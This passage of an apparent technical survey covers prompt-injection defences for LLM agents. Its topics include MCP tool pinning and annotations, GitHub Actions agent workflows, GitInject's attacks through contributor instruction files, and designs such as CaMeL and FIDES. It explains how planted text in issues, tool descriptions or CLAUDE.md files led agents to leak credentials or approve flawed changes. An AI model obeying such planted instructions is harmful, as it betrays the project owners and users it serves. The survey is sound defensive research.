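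Pinning requires no work from the server's author, but honest authors also edit their tool descriptions, for example to correct a mistake or explain a new argument. After each edit, the client has to block the tool or ask the user to approve it again. Someone with ten servers that each change once a month would get only about ten requests a month, nearly all for harmless edits. But a user who can't tell an attack from a rewording will probably just approve it. The client also has to show the full description, and many clients didn't when Invariant Labs tested them.

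A pin covers only the tool's description, so the owner of a remote server can still change what the tool does with the data it receives. Invariant Labs also recommends pinning the server's version, which is practical for a package on the user's own computer. With a remote server, the client has to rely on the version number the server reports.

Signing addresses the separate problem of whether a tool comes from the company it appears to come from. A signature lets a client check who issued the tool's definition and whether anyone has changed it since. Maloyan and Namiot describe a proposal called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, which combines signed definitions, versions that nobody can alter after release, and explicit permissions granted through OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account.

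But a signature proves only where a description came from, so the author of the fact-of-the-day tool could have validly signed both descriptions. The versioning rule would have helped more, because the hostile description would have needed a new version number, and a client could require approval for new versions. Signing also requires every server author to sign, every client to check signatures, and someone to track who owns each key.

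The registries that list MCP servers could do that job, but many don't seem ready. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that researchers got a harmless test version of a malicious server into 9 of 11 registries. The Model Context Protocol project's Security Interest Group, which reviews security proposals, is still working on requirements for proving a server's identity.

Neither pinning nor signing would have helped in the GitHub incident, where the server was genuine and its descriptions hadn't changed.

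### Labels that a server gives its own tools

Since March 2025, MCP has let server authors annotate their tools. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) list four yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. If the author leaves out a hint, the client should assume the worst. A client could use these hints to run read-only tools without asking the user and to show a warning before a deletion.

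A hostile server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by calling the annotations hints and requiring clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. The post says the hints "aren't enforcement" and that anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox.

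Accurate annotations wouldn't necessarily have stopped the GitHub leak either. Reading an issue and reading a private file are both read-only, and proposing a code change doesn't destroy anything. A client that asked for approval only before destructive actions would have let all three through. The danger came from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The maintainers agree that annotations on one tool can't show what other tools the agent has.

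A label on each result would be more useful here than a label on each tool, because the same GitHub tool returns issues written by the owner and by strangers. FIDES labels results within a single system, using a metadata field. GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations in MCP, but the MCP project's group on annotations still lists labels on results as an open question.

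Servers and clients have also been slow to use the existing hints. In March 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, many servers had no annotations and no client showed them in its approval requests. The closest equivalent in a released product was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on. That mode would presumably have blocked the public code change, though data could still leave through another server's tool.

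### Narrower credentials and limits on data flow

A narrow credential limits what an agent can do, however badly an attacker misleads the model. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes one option, an on-behalf-of token, which limits an agent to what its user may do. This matters when a company gives an agent broader access than its employees have. It would not have helped in the GitHub case, because the user was allowed to read both repositories. That case required a token limited to the task, which covered only the public repository.

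Someone has to create that token before the agent starts, possibly without knowing which files the task will need. Goel also notes that narrow tokens complicate people's work and require extra systems to manage. MCP's November 2025 revision made this a little easier. A program can now ask for more permissions as it needs them, according to *Supported Protocol Version*, a page for a third-party MCP library. But an agent that has read a hostile issue may also ask for access to the private repository, and a user who is used to agreeing may grant it.

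Invariant Labs instead proposes a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Once the agent has used the public repository, software between the client and the server blocks calls to any other. This would have stopped the leak without having to detect hostile text. Invariant Labs, which sells software that enforces such rules, says that the agent keeps its full functionality within the limit. However, a developer who wants to copy a fix from a public project into a private one needs both repositories in the same session.

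The rule also depends on the names GitHub's server uses for its tools and arguments, so somebody has to update it if GitHub renames them. It doesn't cover other servers. If the user has a copy of the private code on their computer, an agent with a file-reading tool could read it there and publish it through GitHub without accessing a second repository.

A more general rule, like those in FIDES and CaMeL, would have to track private data from one server to another. MCP has a working group on interceptors, which the project sees as the main place to enforce security decisions while an agent is running. An interceptor could block a call, but it would still need labels from the servers that identify where the data came from.

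### What the protocol's authors have changed

The protocol's maintainers have mostly worked on credentials. In March 2025, they added OAuth-based authorisation, along with the annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In June, they began requiring clients to state which server an access token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain one meant for another (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In November, they set up formal governance and began to grade the official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that developers use to build clients and servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

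The largest revision came out on 28 July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must no longer use one authorisation server's credentials with another. Servers should no longer vary their tool lists between connections, and they should return tools in a consistent order. The maintainers wanted this for efficiency. It would also make it easier to compare hashes of the list, although a hostile server can ignore both tool-list rules.

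Clients can now ask a server to notify them when its tool list changes. This helps users of honest servers keep up to date, but an attacker has no reason to send the notification. To catch an unannounced change, a client would have to fetch the list and compare it with the old one. The changelog lists no requirement that clients make this comparison or tell the user about a change, or that definitions be signed or pinned.

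The July revision also removes the opening exchange in which a client and server agreed on a version. Every request now includes its protocol version, and a server that doesn't support that version returns an error. A client can also ask in advance which versions a server supports. The maintainers describe these as breaking changes and say they don't intend to make such changes often. In future they will wait at least twelve months between marking a feature as deprecated and removing it. This protects developers from sudden breakage, but a deprecated feature with a security weakness could stay in the protocol for a year.

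One of the security changes shows how the maintainers handle this. A client may deal with many authorisation servers, and an attacker can try to confuse it about which one sent a response. To prevent this, the new revision requires clients to check the issuer's name when a response includes it, but only recommends that authorisation servers include it. The maintainers say in their post on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that a later version will expect clients to reject responses without the name. Rejecting them now would presumably have broken logins wherever the authorisation server didn't yet include it.

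The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post says that all four top-grade SDKs, for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, supported the new revision on the day of release, and that those SDKs have close to half a billion downloads a month. A Model Context Protocol announcement says that the Ruby SDK has since joined them, after passing all the project's tests for the new version. But Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says support was still "being rolled out" across its own products that day. Download counts include old versions and repeated automatic installations, so they don't show how many agents use the new revision or how many check for changed descriptions.

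### A dispute over who should check the command

In 2026 OX Security, a security software vendor, argued that MCP's official SDKs had a serious design flaw. Using a method called STDIO, an MCP client can start a server on the same computer by running a command from its configuration, and then exchange text with it directly. An outsider who can change the configuration can make the client run a different command. The company says it did this on six live services. Most of the cases it lists involve ordinary weaknesses in web interfaces, but in Windsurf, a coding editor, a prompt injection was enough, with no action from the user.

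OX Security asked Anthropic to limit what the SDKs would run, either to commands on an allowlist or to servers described in a manifest. By OX Security's account, Anthropic declined. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and said that the way STDIO runs commands was a secure default and that developers were responsible for checking the input. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* likewise refers to a list of intentional behaviours that the project doesn't accept as vulnerabilities.

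Anthropic has a reasonable case, because this feature is meant to start programs. A developer who lets strangers fill in the command has made a mistake that would be dangerous with any such function. OX Security's figure of more than 150 million downloads is also weak evidence of how many applications make that mistake.

On the other hand, OX Security's table lists ten products with flaws of this kind, which suggests the mistake is easy to make. It marks only three as patched and six as "reported", and one has only a warning. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes the researchers as saying this is not "a one-off coding mistake". A safer default in the SDK would protect developers who never think about the question, much as LangChain's new defaults did.

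Such a change would protect a project only once its developers installed the new SDK version, and some would then find that their own servers no longer started. OX Security's claim that it would instantly protect every project built on the SDKs is therefore too optimistic. An allowlist of command names might not be enough either. Upsonic, one of the ten products, already had one, and the researchers got around it through the arguments of a permitted command. A manifest that fixed the whole command, including its arguments, would be stricter. Application developers can get much the same protection without waiting for Anthropic by following OX Security's advice to let user input select only from preconfigured commands.

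## AI agents in GitHub Actions: fixes that live in users' settings

The developers of an MCP client can't correct the servers it connects to. Similarly, companies that publish AI agents for GitHub Actions can't correct their users' settings, because each project keeps its own copy of the file that controls the agent.

GitHub Actions is GitHub's automation service. A project stores workflow files in its repository, and each file specifies what to run after an event, such as a new issue or pull request (a proposed change to the project's code). GitHub then runs the workflow on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. The runner may receive the project's files, a token for acting on the repository and keys for outside services (Microsoft, 2026).

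Workflows originally ran fixed jobs such as tests. Many now start an AI agent, often through an action, a packaged step that someone else publishes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish one for their agents. The workflow file sets which events start the agent, who may start it, which tools it gets and what its token may do. Like application developers, the project's owners therefore choose the permissions for software that another company maintains.

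Agents in GitHub Actions routinely read text written by outsiders. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,265 agent workflows in public repositories as of October 2026. About 38% seemed to review proposed changes, 34% to sort and label issues (triage), and only 6% to write code. In the GitHub MCP incident, a user had asked the agent to look at a stranger's issue, but in GitHub Actions the issue can start the agent by itself.

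### Why old settings survive a corrected action

In 2025 Anthropic told users they could copy its example workflows directly into their repositories. Its current documentation, *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, still includes this method for manual setup.

The provider can fix a flaw in the action's own code by publishing a new version, which workflows that refer to a general version such as "v1" will use on their next run. If the flaw is in the workflow file, the provider can correct the example, but users' existing copies don't change. Anthropic tells users with an older review workflow to either run the setup command again and merge the new files, or edit their copy by hand, which keeps any other changes they have made.

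Some projects don't receive the first kind of fix automatically either. A project can pin an action to one exact revision, which protects it if an attacker tampers with later versions but also keeps it from getting later fixes automatically. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 24% of the dedicated agent actions in workflows that issues or comments can start were pinned. *Claude Code Review*, a workflow file from the router software project OpenWrt, pins a revision of somebody else's modified copy of Anthropic's action. OpenWrt gets a fix from Anthropic only after the fix is added to that copy and OpenWrt updates the pin.

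GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer system, generates the workflow file from a plain-language description. *GH-AWTrace* (2026) covers 25,014 of these workflows in 5,051 repositories. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) reports that 108 of 365 projects had generated at least one workflow from a description in another repository. If the shared description is corrected, those projects presumably don't get the fix until they regenerate the file.

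By default, Anthropic's GitHub action runs only for people with write access to the repository, but a setting called `allowed_non_write_users` lets others start it. Anthropic's own triage example opened the agent to everyone and put no restriction on its tools. In a November 2025 copy of its *Security* page, Anthropic already described the setting as a significant risk, suitable only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. Tenki, which sells its own code reviewer, says that other projects copied the example's open setting.

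### GitInject's tests on live workflows

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agent workflows by running them on GitHub. For each run, a program created a public repository, installed a workflow, planted hostile text and triggered the workflow. It then checked what had changed and deleted the repository. A language model judged whether a review had missed a planted flaw, and the researchers checked each verdict themselves.

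They ran the workflows live because the result can depend on details such as which credentials an earlier step leaves on the runner. To see how much this matters, they compared three simulators with live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task. The attack succeeded on GitHub in 14 of them. AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 and wrongly predicted success for 8 of the other 55. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. None of the three was designed to imitate a runner, so this is mainly a warning against relying on simulated tests for this kind of patch.

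The main tests used eleven named attacks on five workflows, covering agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applied to every workflow, so Isbarov and colleagues count 23 combinations, of which 15 succeeded against at least one model.

| What the attack reached | Combinations tried | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| A credential | 10 | 5 |
| The agent's judgment of a proposed change | 6 | 5 |
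| The names of private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| The project's bill for using the model | 4 | 4 |

Every provider's agent failed at least one test. Each attack ran five times per model and either succeeded every time or failed every time. With so few runs, five successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%, and five failures with a rate as high as 43%.

Projects give agents standing instructions in files such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md. The central finding is that an agent reviewing a pull request loads the contributor's version of these files as guidance from the project's owners, before anyone has accepted the contribution. This happens because the workflow copies the proposed version of the project onto the runner, including any instruction file the contributor has added or changed.

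Leaving aside the attack on cost, only three of the nine models followed any attack placed in the text of an issue or pull request. Seven followed both attacks placed in an instruction file, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and all three Gemini models. In one test, Claude reported a planted security flaw when the contribution had no instruction file but missed it when there was one. Two of the attacks were each reworded ten ways, and every version worked in the instruction file but failed in the pull request's description. The same two attacks also succeeded through the file in every run on GitLab and Hugging Face.

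The models had apparently learned to treat a contributor's description as untrusted, but the software that built their prompts presented the contributor's file as trusted. Better training may not reliably compensate for this fault in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview followed both. All of these models now have successors, which may behave differently.

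The results apply to projects that let outsiders' contributions start the agent automatically. For Gemini, Isbarov and colleagues replaced the trigger in Google's example with one that gives the workflow its secret keys even when a stranger's contribution starts it, an option Google documents with a warning. They left the triggers for Claude and Codex unchanged. According to Anthropic, GitHub withholds secret keys when a stranger's contribution starts a workflow in a public repository, and Claude's action also rejects people without write access. With both protections, a stranger's pull request shouldn't start a Claude review, so the Claude tests are better evidence of what happens once the agent runs than of how many projects a stranger could attack. In September 2026, a GitHub search found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Claude's action, but probably far fewer are exposed to this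 attack.

### Seven candidate patches

Isbarov and colleagues then tested changes that a project could make to its own workflow. They used the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests and five legitimate review tasks.

| Change to the workflow | Legitimate tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't save the GitHub token when copying the project | 5 | 6 |
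| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 | 3 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |
| The first three changes together | 4 | 2 |
| The first three and the author filter | 3 | 0 |

The first change takes one line and had no downside in these tests. Google's example already included it, but the tested Anthropic and OpenAI examples did not. It removes only the saved GitHub token, so it doesn't protect the key the project uses to pay for the model.

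Restricting tools stopped the tested leaks that relied on shell commands, but it also broke one legitimate task that needed the shell. It did not stop any of the four attacks on the agent's judgment or the attack on cost. An agent can write a misleading review without a dangerous tool, just by leaving something out.

Restricting the shell can also leave another tool with the same access. Microsoft found that Anthropic's action removed credentials from shell commands' environment, but its file-reading tool lacked that protection and could reach the project's Anthropic key. Anthropic blocked access to the relevant system files in Claude Code 2.1.128, six days after Microsoft's report. As in PraisonAI, the original protection covered only one route to the data.

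Removing Markdown files takes the contributor's instructions out of the prompt, but it also prevents the agent from reviewing changes to documentation. Some agents load instructions or tools from other file types, which this filter would miss. Anthropic's action replaces only the configuration files at a fixed list of locations, using the copies from the project's own branch, before Claude starts. This keeps the owners' instructions available but can miss an instruction file in a subfolder.

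The author filter stopped all nine attacks because all nine came from outsiders, whose work it excludes from review. It wouldn't help if someone had already merged a hostile instruction file, and hostile text can also arrive by other routes, such as the test output studied in *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). GitHub can also make a run wait for an owner's approval. This blocks every attack until the owner approves the run, but the agent then reads the same text with the same permissions.

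Advice-only permissions prevented the agent from merging a change by itself, but all nine attacks still achieved their original aims. The agent could still leak a credential or give a bad change a clean review. An owner who reads the code carefully may catch the problem, but many owners presumably installed the agent to reduce the amount of code they had to read.

The "denial of wallet" attack, which runs up a project's costs, is less serious than its name suggests. A run cost the project $0.32 when the model refused and $1.11 when it complied, so 100 hostile pull requests would cost at most about $111 plus 400 minutes of runner time. Anthropic recommends limiting turns and running time, which caps the cost of each run but not the number of runs.

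These results mostly fit the claim that a general fix needs several changes. The first three patches alter credentials, tools and the prompt, and together they stopped more attacks than any one alone. The author filter changes only permissions and did better, but like removing the email assistant's sending tool, it works by giving up part of the agent's job.

### How many public workflows remain exposed

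The largest count of exploitable workflows comes from *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, May 2026). The researchers collected 13,392 workflows that use AI actions. Their program traced whether an outsider's text could reach an agent, or reach a later command through a model's answer. It flagged 519 workflows, and the researchers checked these by hand and judged 496 exploitable. They didn't attack the projects to confirm this, and their program missed some flawed workflows.

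That is about 4% of the workflows, but the share differs greatly between actions:

| Action | Workflows found | Judged exploitable | Built-in control on who may start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 (0.2%) | Yes |
| OpenAI's codex-action | 492 | 14 (3%) | Yes |
| Google's run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 (13%) | No |
| GitHub's ai-inference | 795 | 393 (49%) | No |

This is good evidence that defaults matter more than warnings. But projects use these actions for different jobs, so access control can't explain the whole difference. GitHub's action, for example, only returns text, and the danger comes when a later step uses that text in a command. Of the 881 workflows where outsiders' text could reach something sensitive, 335 had effective protection from the action itself. Projects had added an effective check of their own in only 56.

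Wang and colleagues found a control on who may start the action in only 21 of 1,033 actions. Google corrected an exposed example workflow after the researchers reported it. OpenAI's action can limit who starts it, but OpenAI's own Codex repository had opened its issue-labelling workflow to everyone. A provider can supply a safe default and still have a practical reason to turn it off, because an issue labeller is of little use if it can't run on issues from the public.

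Anthropic's current defaults are fairly strict. Besides the check for write access, its action rejects bots unless the project lists them. An agent given a plain-text task has no shell or GitHub access until the workflow grants it. A project that admits users without write access must supply its own GitHub token. But these checks have had flaws. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports that Anthropic rated one group of vulnerabilities in the action 7.8 out of 10, and that attackers had used some variants before the public disclosure.

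Repairing the workflow files is slow because each one has a different owner. Of the 496 exploitable workflows, 153 had problems that others had already reported but nobody had fixed. Wang and colleagues selected 187 of the remaining 343 for disclosure and sent formal reports about 85. The other 102 were in repositories that offered no private way to report a flaw. The researchers had received 26 responses when they wrote the paper, and in 24 cases the owners had accepted the report or fixed the workflow. Seven of the 26 workflows were in files named `summary.yml` that used the same GitHub action, which suggests a common template, although Wang and colleagues don't say so.

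The October data from Ogenrwot and colleagues is newer, but it measures safeguards rather than exploitable flaws. Of the workflows that issues or comments can start, 85% restricted who could start them, but only 19% specified the token's permissions. The rest rely on settings elsewhere, which may not be strict. Another 327 workflows used the trigger that can give outsiders' contributions access to secrets, and only 55% of those restricted who could start them. Ogenrwot and colleagues also estimate that 44% of repositories drop their agent workflows within a year, so some repositories probably remove exposed workflows without fixing them.

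Even weak protections are uncommon in the newer system. Khelifi and colleagues sampled 294 workflow descriptions and settled on labels for the instructions in 288 of them. Only 9.4% of the 288 mentioned defending against prompt injection.

### A triage agent for known contributors only

Suppose a public project receives 50 issues a week, 40 of them from people with no role in the project. An agent reads each new issue, labels it, asks for missing details and closes duplicates. After reading about these attacks, the owners limit the agent to known contributors and give it a read-only GitHub token.

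| What the agent did | Lost by admitting only known contributors | Lost by using a read-only token |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled new issues | 40 of the 50 get no label | The agent can only suggest labels |
| Asked for missing details | Newcomers get no reply | Someone has to post each question |
| Closed duplicates | Strangers' repeat reports stay open | Someone has to close each one |
| Worked at night and at weekends | Strangers' issues wait for an owner | Every change waits for an owner |
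| Wrote a weekly summary on a schedule | Nothing | Nothing, if the owners read it in the run log |

The filter keeps the agent from running on strangers' issues, where it was most useful, since regular contributors probably know which details to include and which labels to choose. An owner could start the agent on a stranger's issue by commenting on it, which is how OpenWrt's review agent starts on pull requests. But the owner would have to write up to 40 comments a week, and the agent would still read the stranger's text. Even an owner who reads the issue first may miss an attack, because Microsoft found real issues containing planted instructions that GitHub doesn't display on the page.

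The weekly summary has the same gap. It runs on a schedule, so the check on authors never applies, but the agent still reads all 50 issues. A stranger could write an issue that makes the summary misleading. The read-only token would stop the agent from using its GitHub access to change the repository, but it doesn't protect the model's API key, which is a separate credential.

The project could restore automatic labelling without giving the agent a token with write access. The agent would suggest labels, and a separate, ordinary script would apply only those on a fixed list. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of check, and GitHub Agentic Workflows can already limit an agent to adding a few labels. If the agent had no other tools, the owners could reasonably go back to letting strangers' issues trigger it, because a successful injection would usually do no worse than add a wrong label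 or increase the project's bill.

Replies to newcomers are harder to restore, because ordinary code can't easily check a freely written comment. The owners could prepare a few standard questions for the agent to choose from. The agent could then ask for a missing version number, but not about anything the owners hadn't anticipated.

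## CaMeL: separating the plan from untrusted data

A triage agent that can only choose from a fixed list of labels or questions can't do much harm, because a hostile issue can only change which item it picks. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) extend this idea to other agents in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their rule is that untrusted content, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current kinds of model, so they describe six designs for more limited agents.

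Agents that can do more with what they read generally give attackers more to influence. In the simplest design, the model picks a predefined action and never reads the result, so text in the result can't affect the model. But the agent also can't use anything it finds. A more flexible agent lists its tool calls before reading anything and then carries them out. A hostile calendar entry can't add a call to that list, but it can change the text of an email that the agent was already going to send.

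In the most elaborate of the six designs, the model writes a complete program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Three people worked on both papers.

### A file-sharing request, step by step

CaMeL builds on the "dual LLM" design that Willison proposed in 2023. In that design, a planning model decides which tools to call but never reads untrusted content, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the planning model's code and records where each value came from.

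Suppose a user asks an assistant to share the budget file with a client, whose address is in Monday's meeting notes. An outsider who can edit those notes has added a paragraph telling the assistant to share the company's contracts too.

The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but not the notes. It writes something like this:

```
notes = find_file("Monday meeting notes")
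address = ask_quarantined("What is the client's email address?", notes)
budget = find_file("budget")
share_file(budget, address)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the notes in a variable. For the second line, the quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address. The hostile paragraph may confuse this model, but the model can't open or share a file, and no line of the program shares the contracts.

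Before running the last line, the interpreter checks the policy for `share_file`. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from notes that outsiders can edit. The policy might allow sharing only with an address the user typed or someone who can already read the file. If neither condition holds, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user to approve it.

This policy check is needed because fixing the plan in advance protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use. The hostile paragraph could also have made the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The program would then have run as planned and shared the budget with the wrong person.

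A program can also contain conditions, such as sharing the file only if the notes say the client has signed. Untrusted text can then determine which branch runs, but it can't add a new one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering" and doesn't count it as a breach of the plan.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

In its original tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL was much more secure than marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request, with a comparatively modest loss of utility, according to a summary by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL. Two injections did succeed in those tests, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following a document's instructions, a kind of attack CaMeL's designers don't try to stop. In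 the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack.

Later tests found a larger loss of utility. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, ran a modified AgentDojo with GPT-5.2. The undefended agent completed 86.5% of legitimate tasks, while CaMeL in strict mode completed 36.5%. Garby and colleagues also found that policy checks blocked every attack but utility collapsed. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL running on MiMo-v2.5.

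The 50-point loss may be larger than most applications would see. Strict mode also tracks indirect influence, such as an untrusted condition that decides which branch runs, and Choi and colleagues had extended the policies to cover the agent's final answer to the user. Peters-Gill and colleagues instead tested CaMeL without policies on 112 industrial tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark. It still lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Planning in advance therefore lowers task completion even without policies, though the loss seems to shrink as models improve.

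CaMeL's security benefit is hard to see in tests with recent models. In Choi and colleagues' tests, ordinary injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the undefended agent. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 without CaMeL resisted all 949 attacks. But both sets of tests used fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues showed that such tests are a poor measure of security against an attacker who adapts. The case for CaMeL is that its planning model never reads the attacker's text, so rewording that text doesn't help the attacker.

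CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, the largest increase of any defence in the comparison.

The increase can be far larger when the agent operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports token counts for 17 such tasks. With CaMeL, input rose from 1.8 million to 2.95 million tokens, and output rose from about 13,000 to 456,000. The planning model had to write long programs covering every screen the agent might encounter. CaMeL also had up to five attempts at each task, which may explain part of the increase.

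### What an existing framework would have to change

| Part of the framework | Change | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | The model writes a program before any tool runs, and an interpreter runs it | Maintainer |
| Tool results | Each tool declares the structure of its results and labels where the data came from | Authors of the tools |
| Permissions | Each tool that can do harm gets a policy | Application developer |
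| Refused calls | The agent tries another way, asks the user or stops | Maintainer and application developer |
| Calls to other agents | Instructions and data travel separately | Maintainer |

These changes affect prompt construction, the tool interface and permissions, which fits the claim that a fix for the whole class must change all three.

CaMeL's planning model writes code to extract fields from tool results it never reads, so it needs to know their structure beforehand. An ordinary agent can call the tool and look at the result. The tool descriptions in AgentDojo and AssetOpsBench didn't specify this structure, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to all of them. They consider this a modest, one-time job. That seems right for a fixed set of tools, but an agent that connects to other people's MCP servers would need new descriptions whenever a server's output format changed.

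The interpreter is also hard to write correctly. Choi and colleagues found that CaMeL's normal mode lost the untrusted label when the quarantined model extracted a value, so the value could get past the policies. They reported this as a bug to CaMeL's designers.

Garby and colleagues found a subtler gap. Suppose a program sets the recipient to the finance team and changes it to the legal team only if the notes mention a dispute. If they don't, the interpreter may label "finance" as trusted because that name came from the program, even though whoever edited the notes influenced the choice by leaving the dispute out.

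Retrying after a refused call can also leak some private data because, as Garby and colleagues point out, whether an attempt fails can depend on that data. FIDES, the system from Costa and colleagues, tells the model that a policy blocked the call and lets it try something else. CaMeL originally reran failed tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues' version doesn't retry, which avoids the leak but presumably fails some tasks that a second attempt would have completed.

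### Several agents, each running CaMeL

Many frameworks let one agent delegate work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that running CaMeL separately in each agent doesn't secure the group. In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. A database agent retrieved the applicants' details, which included a planted instruction. The coordinator put the summary into its message to a third agent, which sends notifications.

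The third agent treated that message as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider. The coordinator and the database agent had both followed their plans correctly, but the untrusted text became trusted when it passed from one agent to another.

In the repaired version, one agent calls another with two arguments, a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the message, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. This separates instructions from data, as a parameterised query does for a database.

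Across five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the repaired version. On AssetOpsBench, the repair lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average. The proof covers only agents arranged in a tree, each with one parent. Agents that share memory or message each other freely would need further work.

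### Tasks whose next step depends on what was read

In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of CaMeL's failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a program too early. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected result can call another tool, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it. In several cases, a subordinate agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the main program continued without accounting for the difference.

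A request to read a file and follow its instructions is harder still, because the user wants the file to choose the actions. With policies turned off, Garby and colleagues saw CaMeL's planning model write a loop that read each instruction in the file and called the matching tool. This completed the task, but it also let anyone who could edit the file control the agent, even though the planning model never read the file and the separation between the models remained intact.

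They note that four independently built systems have trouble with the same few cases, and they regard these cases as a limit of the whole approach. That seems right, because when a user lets a document determine which actions to take, a record of where the instructions came from cannot show which ones the user would have wanted.

Many tasks need much less information from the document. For example, the decision to create a calendar event may depend only on whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can use its quarantined model to check for one, restricting the output to yes or no. The main model uses that answer to choose the next step, while the meeting details stay in a variable. The email's author can still influence that choice, but can't pass an instruction to the main model through a single yes or no.

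### A bug fixer that doesn't read the bug report

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole design on such restricted answers. The quarantined agent can pass the main agent whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, but not free text. The designer also limits the length of lists, because a long enough list of numbers could encode a message.

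The hardest test used an agent that fixes software bugs from public reports. A quarantined agent reads the report and explores a copy of the project. It then passes on the type of bug, the likely size of the fix, and a list of suspicious places in the code. Each entry in the list contains a file number, the first and last line numbers, and a role such as "suspected to contain the bug".

A planning agent uses this to write three repair plans. A quarantined judge, which can read the original report, picks one and returns only its number. The main agent, which has not read the report, then makes the repair on a clean copy of the project.

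The quarantined agent explores the project by running shell commands, so it does have tools. An injected instruction could make it run harmful commands, so the design is safe only if the agent's copy of the project is isolated from anything valuable.

A revised version of the paper gives these results:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, defended |
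|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence didn't measurably reduce performance on shopping and scheduling, because a few numbers or time slots contain most of what those agents need. The shopping agent, for instance, receives two scores for each product review. Performance fell more on bug reports, because the explanation in ordinary language often matters. Jacob and colleagues argue that 45% is still useful and that better models will raise it.

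Jacob and colleagues accept that choosing what to pass on takes work, and the bug fixer's list needed considerable testing. A framework maintainer could supply the mechanism, but each application developer would have to design the list for their own task. An attacker can still mislead the agent within the permitted types. A false report might claim that a correct password check is faulty, and the agent might then break the check by trying to fix it. Jacob and colleagues treat this as deception rather than prompt injection, but the result would be just as bad for the project's owners.

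### FIDES compared with an undefended agent

In FIDES, the model chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, rather than writing a complete program in advance. The framework hides a piece of data only if reading it would make the history less trusted. This design makes FIDES easier to fit into an existing agent loop than CaMeL.

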